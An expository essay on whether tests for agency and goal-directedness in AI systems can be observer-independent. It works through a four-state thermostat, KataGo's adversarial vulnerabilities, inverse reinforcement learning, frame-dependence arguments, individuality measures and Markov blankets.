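# Observer-independent tests for agency and goal-directedness in AI systems

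## Agents, goals and the choices an observer makes

An agent is, roughly, a system that steers what happens toward some outcomes rather than others. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists all use the word, mostly without trouble, because people and animals are clearly agents and stones clearly are not. For the systems in between, researchers have proposed tests that calculate whether an agent is present, or what goal it has, from the system's dynamics, meaning the rule by which each state leads to the next. Researchers still disagree about how much the result depends on the dynamics and how much on choices someone made before the calculation.

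A rock, a thermostat and a go-playing program all end up in some states far more reliably than in others. The rock rolls down a hill and stops at the bottom. The thermostat turns a heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The program, a trained neural network, receives a board position and returns a move, and it beats professionals. A tendency toward an outcome therefore can't distinguish the three.

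Almost nobody calls a rock an agent, but people disagree about thermostats. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) note that some accounts would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, but they side with the intuition that it merely reacts. Bennett gives a more specific reason for doubt in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. The thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and one can explain that regularity completely without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, would instead ask whether describing the system in terms of beliefs and desires predicts its behavior well, an approach he calls the intentional stance.

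### Goals that nobody wrote down

No short rule of Bennett's kind is available for the go network. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied KataGo, the strongest public go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that turns what a system has observed into actions. KataGo's network has a policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. On an empty 19 × 19 board, the policy head assigns probabilities to 19 × 19 + 1 = 362 moves, including the pass, and these probabilities add up to 1.

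Nobody programmed those probabilities. In training of this type, as *Learning to Play* (2026) lays it out, the network starts from random weights and plays against itself, with a tree search choosing the moves. Each game ends with an outcome z of +1 or −1, and the training algorithm then changes the weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the outcome that the network predicted, p its move probabilities, π the probabilities that the search arrived at, and the last term a penalty on large weights. Winning enters through z. When training stops, z drops out and only the weights remain. The result is a frozen policy, one whose parameters no longer change, and none of those parameters carries the label "win".

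Wang and colleagues' results make it less obvious that the frozen network's goal is to win. They trained an opponent that won 99.9% of games against the network when it played without search. The opponent led the network to pass too early, which ended the game in a position that lost under the rules the network had trained on. A second opponent, using a different strategy, still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human amateurs beat both opponents. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new opponent won 91% of games against a later KataGo network, which gave away two stones for nothing.

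One can read this as a system that pursues winning and sometimes blunders, or as a system that pursues something which coincides with winning as long as the opponent plays like itself. The blunders alone don't show which reading is right, because consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a missing goal, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. Good play during training doesn't show it either, because two different goals can produce identical behaviour in training and differ only elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this ambiguity formally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) retells the standard example, in which an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went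 to the old spot.

Tests for goals matter in AI because a system's goals come from training rather than from anything developers wrote in, so anyone who wants to know them has to find them in the finished system. The goals do seem to leave traces there. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach a single object of a given colour and shape, some of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then placed the agents in mazes with two objects and counted which one each agent reached first. Nothing in training had rewarded a consistent ranking. Yet a model that gave each object a score, and made the probability of choosing one object over another depend only on the difference between their scores, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Features from a first training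 stage also kept some of their value after a second stage that rewarded something else.

That is decent evidence for something goal-like, but it depends on the candidate goals Brown and Young chose. They considered only objects with colours and shapes as things an agent might value, so an agent's attraction to, say, a corner of the maze would have looked like noise.

### Four conditions for agency

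A stricter approach sets conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, whatever anyone thinks of it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, name three conditions (individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity) and include adaptive regulation in their final definition. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, list adaptive regulation separately, making four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts in light of them.

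Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must create its own boundary. If an observer had to draw it, that observer would also be an agent and would need someone else to draw a boundary around it, and so on without end. Hooks and gears hold a clock together, but what belongs to it *as a clock* still depends on the people who use it to tell the time. A living cell, by contrast, makes and repairs its own membrane.

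Being the source of one's actions turns out to be hard to measure. Counting energy fails on a gliding bird, which spends very little and lets the wind do the work. Statistical influence fails on a person who dives off a cliff, whose path differs from that of a person who falls only during a split second. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation. Write a for the state of the agent and e for the state of the environment:

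da/dt = F_Q(a, e),  de/dt = G_Q(a, e),  Δp = M_T(a), with p in Q

The first two equations are symmetrical because each side affects the other under shared conditions Q. The third applies only during some interval T, when the agent alone changes one of those conditions, p. The diver's leg muscles make such a change when they launch the diver from solid ground into free fall.

Agency also requires norms, because a Parkinson's tremor meets both requirements so far and still isn't an action. The system must be able to fail by its own standard, not an onlooker's. For a cell, that standard is its continued existence. Adaptive regulation combines these requirements. The changes the system makes to its coupling with the environment must help maintain some of the processes that make it up. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all the requirements, but a kitten warmed by its mother doesn't, because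 the mother does the regulating.

The rock and the thermostat fail this standard, and KataGo apparently does too, since its weights stay intact however badly it plays. Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things, though. They allow for self-sustaining networks of habits or of neural activity. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still bases agency on autonomous systems far from equilibrium, in which goals take the place of equilibria.

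The definition may still depend on an observer. It picks the system out "among a set of processes", and someone has to supply the set. It also separates variables from parameters, and the 2009 paper lists what counts as a change of parameter as a potential problem. *A Matter of Time* (2026), from the same tradition, acknowledges that a taxonomy of this sort needs measurable criteria before anyone can detect or refute agency in a laboratory. The tests in the following sections are attempts at such criteria, and a very small system is enough to show the difficulties they face.

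### A thermostat with four states

Suppose a room R is either cold or warm and a heater H is either off or on. At each step, the heater turns on if the room was cold and off if it was warm, while the room becomes warm if the heater was on and cold if it was off. The joint states form a cycle, so each row of the table leads to the next and the last row leads back to the first.

| Position | Room R | Heater H | Heater right for the room? |
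|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cold | off | no |
| 1 | cold | on | yes |
| 2 | warm | on | no |
| 3 | warm | off | yes |

The heater follows a very simple policy in which it turns on with probability 1 after the room is cold and off with probability 1 after the room is warm.

The entropy of a variable X measures uncertainty about its value. It is S(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, where p is the probability of each value. (Textbooks usually write H for entropy, but here H is the heater.) For someone who knows nothing about the position in the cycle, the four states are equally likely, so S(R, H) = 4 × ¼ × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The entropy of the room alone is 1 bit.

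Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = S(X) + S(Y) − S(X, Y). The mutual information between the room and the heater at the same moment is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. The thermostat does link the two, but the link takes one step to appear. The mutual information between the heater now and the room at the next step is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

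Intervening on a variable means setting it rather than observing it. If an onlooker sees that the heater is on, the probability that the room was cold one step earlier is 1. If the onlooker switches the heater on, its state gives no information about whether the room was cold earlier, and the probability stays at ½. Information measures computed from observation alone do not distinguish between these two cases.

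A coarse-graining groups several detailed states into one, and the choice of grouping can change how predictable the same deterministic cycle appears. If the states are grouped by room temperature, a cold room is followed by a cold or a warm one with probability ½ each, and every next step has 1 bit of uncertainty. The uncertainty falls to 0 bits if they are grouped by the last column of the table, because "right" always leads to "wrong" and "wrong" to "right".

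### The same table as a clock

Suppose a clock's hand moves through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. Its transition table is the thermostat's table with the last three columns removed. Any quantity that depends only on which state follows which has the same value for both systems, so a test that uses only such quantities must classify both as agents or neither. Putting either system into a different state once and letting it run doesn't distinguish them, because the transition table already determines what follows.

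The thermostat, unlike the clock, is divided into a room and a heater. Apart from renaming, there are exactly three ways to describe four states with two yes-or-no variables, one for each pair of the last three columns of the table. With room and heater, each variable depends at the next step only on the other, and this feedback loop makes people think of control. With room and "right", there is no loop, because "right" flips at every step regardless of the room, while the room changes exactly when the heater was right. With heater and "right", the dependence is also one-way. Feedback therefore appears in only one of the three descriptions, even though it looks like a fact about the mechanism.

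Hilary Putnam argued that even a rock, with no moving parts, can be relabelled as the clock was, and Chalmers (1996) goes through the argument in detail in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* To apply it to the thermostat, an observer could watch a rock for eight minutes. The rock's total physical state never repeats, so the observer can label the states it passes through in the first and fifth minutes "cold, off", those in the second and sixth "cold, on", and so on. Under these labels, the rock runs through the thermostat's cycle twice.

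Chalmers objects that the names fit only what actually happened, whereas a real implementation must also make the right transitions under other conditions and from other starting points. But he then shows that any physical system with a clock (a part that runs reliably through a sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it) meets this requirement. Such a system implements every automaton without inputs, including the transitions it never actually makes. He therefore ties implementation to a more demanding class of automata. For the thermostat, one would want to require that the room and heater be separate physical parts. That seems right, but it again raises the question of who decides what the parts are.

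### What a test needs besides the dynamics

A free choice is anything a test requires that the system's dynamics do not supply. The full set of free choices behind a verdict is its reference frame. Seven free choices recur throughout the literature on agency.

| Free choice | Room and heater | Go network |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | the heater alone, or heater and room | the network alone, or network and tree search |
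| Variables | room and heater, or room and "right" | weights, internal activations, or moves |
| Scale | four states, or two lumps | single stones, or groups and territory |
| Time step | one step, or two | one move, or a whole game |
| Input distribution | how often the room is cold | positions from self-play, or from a hostile opponent |
| Candidate goals | a warm room, or a room that keeps changing | winning, or winning against copies of itself |
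| Prior | how plausible each goal is beforehand | the same, over far more goals |

Some of these choices matter more than they appear to. If the boundary encloses both the heater and the room, the system has no inputs or outputs, so it has nothing to act on. Even experts can make mistakes here. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in their class of systems without memory, but put "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in the class above it. Bennett's device suggests how this can happen. Between 66 and 70 degrees, its switch stays in its last position, so the device has one bit of memory if the switch is inside the boundary.

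Whether an observer detects the thermostat can depend on the time step. An observer who records only every second step sees the room alternate between cold and warm and the heater between off and on, with neither influencing the other. The mutual information between the heater's current state and the room's state at the next recorded step falls from 1 bit to 0. An observer who records only every fourth step sees no change in either.

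The input distribution matters as much, even when the heater's rule stays the same. If the room is cold half the time, the heater's next position carries 1 bit of information about the room. If an experimenter keeps the room cold 90% of the time, it carries −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, and if the room is always cold, it carries 0 bits.

The choice of candidate goals can reverse the verdict. If the goal is a warm room, the thermostat achieves it half the time, which is no better than a heater switched by coin toss and worse than one stuck on. If the goal is a room that never stays at one temperature for three consecutive steps, the thermostat always succeeds, while the coin-toss heater fails in a quarter of all three-step runs. When two goals predict the record equally well, an observer can't use the record to choose between them, so a goal the observer thought nine times as likely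 as the other beforehand is still nine times as likely afterwards.

### Three meanings of "observer-independent"

People who call a test objective often don't say which of these choices it removes, or how. The strongest claim would be that the test is choice-free, meaning that it takes only the system's dynamics as input. A choice-free test can exist for a bare transition table, but it can't tell a thermostat from a clock, so it can't test for what most people mean by control. Such a test might do better on richer dynamics, with real inputs or parts that physics keeps separate.

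A more modest claim is that a theorem fixes the choices. If the four states must be grouped into two lumps, each with one definite successor, the only solution is "right" and "wrong". But someone chose to require two lumps and definite successors, and the resulting description happens to be the most clock-like one available. A uniqueness proof moves the choice from the answer to the requirement. This is often real progress, because a requirement is easier to argue about than a picture somebody drew, but someone still has to defend the requirement.

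The third possibility is a robust verdict, one that stays the same under every reasonable choice. The four-state system never settles down in any of the three two-variable descriptions, so that verdict is robust, but the verdict that it contains a feedback loop is not. Robustness therefore depends on which choices count as reasonable. For the thermostat, one can insist on the variables "room" and "heater" because a wall and a cable separate the two, while "right" is not a physical thing. A trained network provides much less basis for choosing. Its weights are separate numbers, but nobody has shown that they are the units in which a goal would appear.

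Abel and colleagues doubt that the observer's choices can ever be eliminated, because each of the four conditions requires an arbitrary choice. Kagan and colleagues reply that agency would then be a property of the perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

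## The argument that agency depends on a frame of reference

Kagan and colleagues assume in their reply that a property can't be both objective and relative to a perspective. Abel and colleagues accept that agency is relative to a frame of reference, and argue for this by taking each condition for agency in turn.

The boundary between a system and its surroundings can be drawn in more than one place. Niels Bohr's example was a person wielding a stick, which can be counted as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Jiang showed that quantities as basic as the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary lies. Deciding whether a system is the source of its actions also requires choosing a set of causal variables. Kenton and colleagues, who developed a method for finding agents in causal models, state that its results are relative to that choice.

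Every system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal, so attributing goals requires a principle that separates meaningful ones from silly ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Deciding whether a system adapts also requires a standard for which changes count. The heater in the four-state example responds to the room but always follows the same rule, so it adapts if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

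Once someone has drawn a boundary, agency consists of meeting all of the last three conditions, so Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame too. They call their argument "purely philosophical". They give no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no formal proof.

The last step of the argument doesn't follow as it stands, because a conjunction can stay false while its parts vary. Suppose one observer draws the boundary around the heater and takes a warm room to be the goal. The heater responds to the room, but it achieves the goal no more often than a coin toss would. Another observer draws the boundary around both heater and room and takes the goal to be a room that keeps changing. That system always achieves its goal, but it has no inputs to respond to. The observers disagree about both adaptation and goal-directedness, yet neither finds an agent. Both conditions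 hold only if an observer combines the first boundary with the second goal, so the argument must also assume that observers can combine these commitments freely.

The premises also differ in strength. Abel and colleagues say that "nearly all" agents admit many boundaries, but only that cases exist in which the causal variables determine whether there is an agent. Some systems may therefore fail at least one condition in every frame, which is enough to rule out agency, so it is easier to show that a system is not an agent than that it is one. Kagan and colleagues propose only a necessary condition, that the rule by which a system transforms its input must change as a result of the system's own activity. KataGo's network seems to fail this condition because its weights are frozen. A language model is a harder case because it writes text one piece at a time, and what it has already written affects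 how it continues. One can count that text as input, as memory or as part of the rule.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) criticizes approaches that model agents from the outside because their conclusions may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. This problem can be stated more precisely for goals.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards, usually with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from a given policy.

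Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy π is optimal. Write Q(s, a) for the expected sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The policy is optimal exactly when

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a

which means that deviating once never pays. If the reward is zero everywhere, both sides are zero and the condition holds for any policy whatsoever. Rock, thermostat and go program are all perfect at pursuing nothing.

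Banning the zero reward doesn't help much, because every deterministic policy is still optimal for some reward that isn't constant. A reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and 0 for anything else, makes that policy the only optimal one.

*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) offers a partial solution for systems that also get a bonus for keeping their choices random. These systems choose better actions with higher probability rather than with certainty, so the probabilities reflect how much better one action is than another. An observer can resolve the ambiguity by comparing behaviour under two different values of γ, or in sufficiently different environments, but has to know that the system turns rewards into actions in this particular way.

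### Three ways to split a thermostat

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat a policy as the result of two unknowns, a reward R and a planner p, where a planner is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof uses a planner that returns π for every reward. An observer who knows how a system behaves in every situation therefore still can't rule out any reward.

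Here are three of the pairs that fit the thermostat. The heater usually turns on in a cold room and off in a warm one.

| Split | Reward for the usual action | Reward for the opposite action | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | takes the usual action, whatever the reward |

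All of these splits produce the same heater, but they imply very different actions for anyone trying to help it achieve its goal. A helper who believed the rational split would leave the wiring alone. One who believed the anti-rational split would reverse it, and one who believed the indifferent split would have no reason to do either.

Most people would prefer another explanation, perhaps that the thermostat wants a warm room and low bills but acts as if a warm room would stay warm with the heater off. In the four-state system, a heater stuck on would keep the room warm all the time. This explanation also fits, but it requires two desires and a false belief.

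The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. In the other direction, one can build each pair in the table from the policy with a short instruction, such as "pay 1 for doing what π does". If c is the cost of these instructions in some programming language, then for every pair (p, R) that fits,

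K(table pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

The pairs in the table are therefore within c of the simplest possible, and in any reasonable language c is small.

That doesn't yet show that simplicity picks the wrong pair, because the intended one might be just as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is more complex. They argue that a good account of a person has to specify every bias and its strength, and that cultures differ about what counts as rational. This evidence is weak, because any account of human behaviour would be long, and one based on desires and biases may be the shortest. The construction would also count against using simplicity in physics, where one can replace the laws and the initial state of the universe with a single "law" that outputs everything that ever happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to physics.

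Reversing the signs is harder to dismiss. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p does with each reward what p would do with its negative. Even the intended pair has such a counterpart, however simple the intended pair is. The reversal takes a few extra symbols, and a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so ten bits make a difference of about a thousand to one. But which pair needs the extra symbols can depend on whether the language someone chose for the descriptions has "take the maximum" or "take the minimum" as its basic instruction.

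Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people, who often agree about one another's goals, must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

Most of this is about *which* goal a system has, while Abel and colleagues' premise is about *whether* it has one. The indifferent split addresses the second question, because it accounts for the same behaviour without any goal. So their premise about goals looks sound if behaviour is the only evidence.

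### What physics does with frames

Even if every verdict on agency needs prior choices, those choices may not be arbitrary. Velocity also depends on a choice of frame, but it is not a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks forward at 2 metres per second in a train travelling at 30 has a speed of 2 relative to the train and 32 relative to the track. The rule v′ = v − u converts a velocity from one frame to another, where u is the velocity of the new frame relative to the old one. Some quantities, such as the difference in velocity between two passengers, are the same in every frame. In special relativity the rule is different, and observers disagree about the time t and the distance x between two events, but they agree about (ct)² − x², where c is the speed of light.

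Abel and colleagues use the physicists' term "frame of reference" without either of these things. They also leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. If any are, it is wrong to call the choice arbitrary.

The thermostat has an exact rule for changing frames. If 1 stands for warm, on and right, and 0 for cold, off and wrong, then the heater is 1 exactly when "room" and "right" differ. This rule translates the description with room and heater into the one with room and "right", and back. The translation preserves the cycle of length four but not the feedback loop. Any property that is preserved under every relabelling of the four states is one the thermostat shares with the clock.

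Physicists avoid this by restricting the frames. The rule v′ = v − u covers frames that move at a steady velocity relative to one another, and a body has the same acceleration in all of them. If accelerating frames are also allowed, the body's acceleration depends on the frame too. The more changes of description one permits, the fewer properties stay the same, so whether a property counts as frame-independent depends on which frames are allowed.

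*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) works out such a restriction for one kind of change, from a detailed causal model to a coarser one. In its models, each variable has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value. An agent is a variable whose mechanism is always a best response to the other mechanisms, given some utility function. If the utility function is constant, every variable counts as an agent, which is the zero-reward problem again. The paper therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

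The coarse model needs one map for the values of variables and another for interventions. The two maps must agree, so that intervening in the detailed model and translating the outcome gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model. Jørgensen and colleagues then prove that agency can't always appear at the higher level. A coarse variable made up of several parts is not a non-trivial agent if none of the parts' mechanisms responds to any other mechanism, the translation loses no information about the variable's direct causes, and every coarse intervention has a detailed counterpart.

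Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated 1,000 citizens of five countries voting on pollution levels. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether they could predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with always predicting the level from before the change, this cut the error by 95.0% under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, in which voters pay for the costs they impose on others, and by 88.6% when the median vote decided. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it made the error 9.3% larger. The researchers chose the form of the countries' preferences by hand, so the measure is relative to a frame. But they used the same form each time, and the differences came from the voting systems.

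### Patterns that compress the data

The idea of judging a description by how well it predicts comes from Dennett. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern is real, rather than merely apparent, if the data can be compressed, meaning that some description is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds it. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of ten rows of 90 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few mistakes, "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is a shorter description. Naming one dot out of 900 takes log₂ 900 ≈ 10 bits, so nine mistakes add only about 90 bits.

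Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a single rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a computer of about 10¹³ cells in this grid and have it play chess. The rule determines what every cell will do, but an onlooker who guesses that the computer is playing chess can predict its next move with a tiny fraction of the work. This shortcut exists whether or not anyone adopts the point of view needed to use it.

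This answers part of the argument from frames. The length of the shortest description depends on the language, but the difference between any two languages has a fixed limit, however long the record gets. The saving from a persistent pattern grows with the record, so enough data will outweigh the choice of language. But no amount of data will separate the three splits of the thermostat, because they predict exactly the same record. Compression can therefore establish that there is a pattern without establishing which goal belongs in its description, or whether any does.

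It does suggest when a goal is worth mentioning. The thermostat's table has four rows, and adding a goal doesn't shorten it. But a good player who knows that the go program picks strong moves can predict many of its moves without knowing any of its weights.

Dennett doesn't expect compression to yield a single best interpretation. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates how much interpretations can differ. He imagines Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her well over the long run and treat their misses as noise, but they sometimes bet on opposite outcomes, and neither account can be converted into the other as Fahrenheit can into Celsius. Dennett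 argues that there may be no deeper fact about whose account is right, in which case the choice of pattern is up to the observer.

### Searle's wall

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle (1990) argued that nobody could discover that something is intrinsically a digital computer, because it is one only relative to an observer who reads its physical states as symbols. He suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern of moving molecules in it must match the program. A stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but Searle thought this would miss the point, because being a symbol isn't a physical property. He took a slightly weaker position in *The New York Review of Books*, writing that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers, though someone might.

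If goals are like symbols in this respect, a test for goals can only measure how an observer interprets the system. Rajcic and Søgaard defend a view like this about goal-directedness.

Chalmers objects that the labels on Putnam's rock fit only what actually happened, and the same objection applies to the wall. He describes a more demanding class of automata in which each state has several components, and each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system.

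The clock example shows how much this can exclude. Suppose someone opens a window and keeps the room cold. The thermostat's heater comes on and stays on. Now suppose the clock carries the thermostat's labels, and someone wants to change "warm" to "cold" without changing the "heater" label. They have to push the hand back to 1 if it is at position 2, or forward to 0 if it is at position 3. Opening the window is a single act, but the same change on the clock takes one of two different acts, and the person has to look at the hand to know which. The labels "room" and "heater" therefore fit the thermostat better than the clock, for a reason that doesn't appear in the transition table.

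Critics reply that this only works if there are limits on how the observer may define states. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that an observer who may define them in any way, including as lists of alternatives joined by "or", can reproduce the counterfactuals too. Such an observer can count "back from 2 or forward from 3" as one act. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a recent result by Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects Chalmers's appeal to counterfactuals altogether. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, raises a separate worry that one system may implement several automata at once, even under a strict theory.

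Chalmers seems right that physical parts and possible interventions limit the readings of a system, though his critics also seem right that they do so only after someone has excluded gerrymandered parts. Causal roles can't always replace an observer's labels. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) draws on the view that a computational state is identical with its causal role in the mechanism, whatever an observer calls it. But in a bare cycle of four states, every state has the same role, following one state and leading to another, so roles alone don't distinguish "cold, off" from "warm, on".

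### What a rebuttal would have to supply

A test can involve choices and still refute Abel and colleagues. It needs a class of admissible frames that can be defended without appealing to the judgements of agency they lead to, and a measure of agency that either stays the same across the class or changes by a known rule. The measure must also distinguish the thermostat from the clock. The result is trivial if the class contains only one frame, and the four-state example shows that no such measure exists if the class contains every relabelling of the states.

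Identifying a system's goal requires evidence beyond its behaviour, because the rational and anti-rational splits predict the same behaviour. One could look inside the system, for instance at KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning, but the choice of which internal quantities to read then becomes part of the frame of reference. Alternatively, one could measure something that both splits share, without trying to name the goal.

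Abel and colleagues have not fully proved their claim either. They would have to show that every defensible class of frames contains two that lead to opposite verdicts, and that this holds for systems in general rather than for a few examples. The obvious place to start is the system's boundary, because a system has no inputs, outputs or actions to test until someone draws that boundary.

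## Finding the boundary of an agent

Some researchers have tried to calculate an individual's boundary instead of choosing it themselves. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. They imagine visitors surveying another planet without knowing what life there looks like, and they want the visitors to be able to identify individuals from measurements. On this definition, an ant colony can be an individual, and individuality comes in degrees.

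### What a system carries forward

Let X be the present state of a candidate system, X′ its state one step later, and Y the present state of everything else. The conditional mutual information I(X′; Y | X) is the amount by which Y reduces uncertainty about X′ for someone who already knows X. Krakauer and colleagues use three quantities:

A* = I(X′; X)

A = I(X′; X | Y)

nC = I(X′; Y | X)

A*, or organismal individuality, is what the system's present state tells about its next one. A, or colonial individuality, is what that state still adds for someone who knows the surroundings. Environmental determination, nC, is what the surroundings add for someone who knows the system. One can credit the system first or the surroundings first, but the total is the same:

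I(X′; X, Y) = A* + nC = A + I(X′; Y)

In the four-state thermostat, with all four states equally likely, the heater can be tested first as the candidate. Its present state gives 0 bits of information about its next state, and the room gives 1 bit, so A* = 0 and nC = 1. If the candidate is the heater and room together, its present state fully determines its next state and A* = 2 bits, so the individual is the loop formed by the heater and room, not the heater alone.

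That result depends on several of the free choices listed earlier, as the other rows of this table show.

| Candidate | Outside it | Conditions | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heater | room | one step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| heater and room | nothing | one step | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| room | heater | one step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| room | "right" | one step | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "right" | room | one step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
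| heater | room | two steps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| heater | room | one step, heater known to start out wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The room's colonial individuality rises from 0 to 1 bit when an observer describes its surroundings by "right" instead of "heater", even though the room behaves the same way. Neither "right" nor the room's current temperature alone predicts its next temperature, but the two together do. If an observer records only every second step, the heater always flips between records and so predicts itself perfectly, which makes the device on the wall an individual after all.

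In the last row, the heater starts in the wrong state for the room's temperature, so its state reveals that temperature and observing the room adds no information. That makes nC 0, even though the heater still responds only to the room. Krakauer and colleagues note that this kind of closure doesn't require causal independence. But the heater is a counterexample to their description elsewhere of a system with minimal nC as "completely insensitive to the environment".

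### Why the boundary keeps growing

*A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to split n variables into a system and an environment. This gives two ways for the thermostat but more than a trillion for 40 variables, so a search needs a rule for when to stop. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proposed adding variables until adding more no longer improves how well the system's state predicts its future.

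This rule doesn't limit the agent to the thermostat. Suppose a four-position clock runs in the building next door, unconnected to the heater or the room. The clock's current position perfectly predicts its next one, so adding the clock to the system raises A* from 2 to 4 bits. The 2020 paper proves that A* and A never fall as the system grows. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that a precise boundary requires a penalty on size, but they don't specify one.

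Which system scores best depends on the cost of including variables. Suppose each yes-or-no variable costs λ bits. The thermostat scores 2 − 2λ, and the thermostat with the clock scores 4 − 4λ. If λ is below 1, adding another clock always improves the score, and if λ is above 1, the best system is an empty one. No value of λ makes the thermostat the single best system. A cost that grows faster than linearly with the number of variables can, but someone has to choose how fast it grows.

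*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule for model ecosystems. A group of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and any addition makes the prediction worse. A* never falls when variables are added, so this rule needs a measure that can, such as bits per variable. By that measure, the thermostat and the thermostat plus the clock tie at 1 bit per variable. The rule still seems to lack a requirement that the parts be connected to one another.

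### Markov blankets

The most influential attempt to define a boundary mathematically looks at what separates a system from its surroundings. Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in the 1980s as a tool for statistical inference. A set of variables b is a blanket for a set z if, for anyone who knows b, the remaining variables s give no further information about z:

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b)

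Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, illustrate a Markov blanket with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and two neighbours may phone when they hear it. The blanket of "movement" consists of its causes (burglar and cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the surge). Someone who knows all four learns nothing more about the movement from the neighbours' calls.

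The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, turns this tool into a definition of a thing. It divides a system into internal states z, external states s and a blanket b between them, which change according to

ds/dt = f_s(s, b) + noise

db/dt = f_b(s, b, z) + noise

dz/dt = f_z(b, z) + noise

Neither s nor z appears in the other's equation, so they can affect each other only through the blanket. The blanket has sensory states, which act on the inside, and active states, which act on the outside. Friston argued that the internal states of any such system appear to infer what is happening outside. If that is right, an observer who finds a blanket has found something that perceives and acts.

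Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, show that the literature uses two definitions of a blanket. The first requires that inside and outside don't influence each other directly, as in the equations above. The second requires that they are statistically independent, given the blanket's present state, once the system has settled into its long-run distribution. Biehl and colleagues prove by counterexample that neither definition implies the other.

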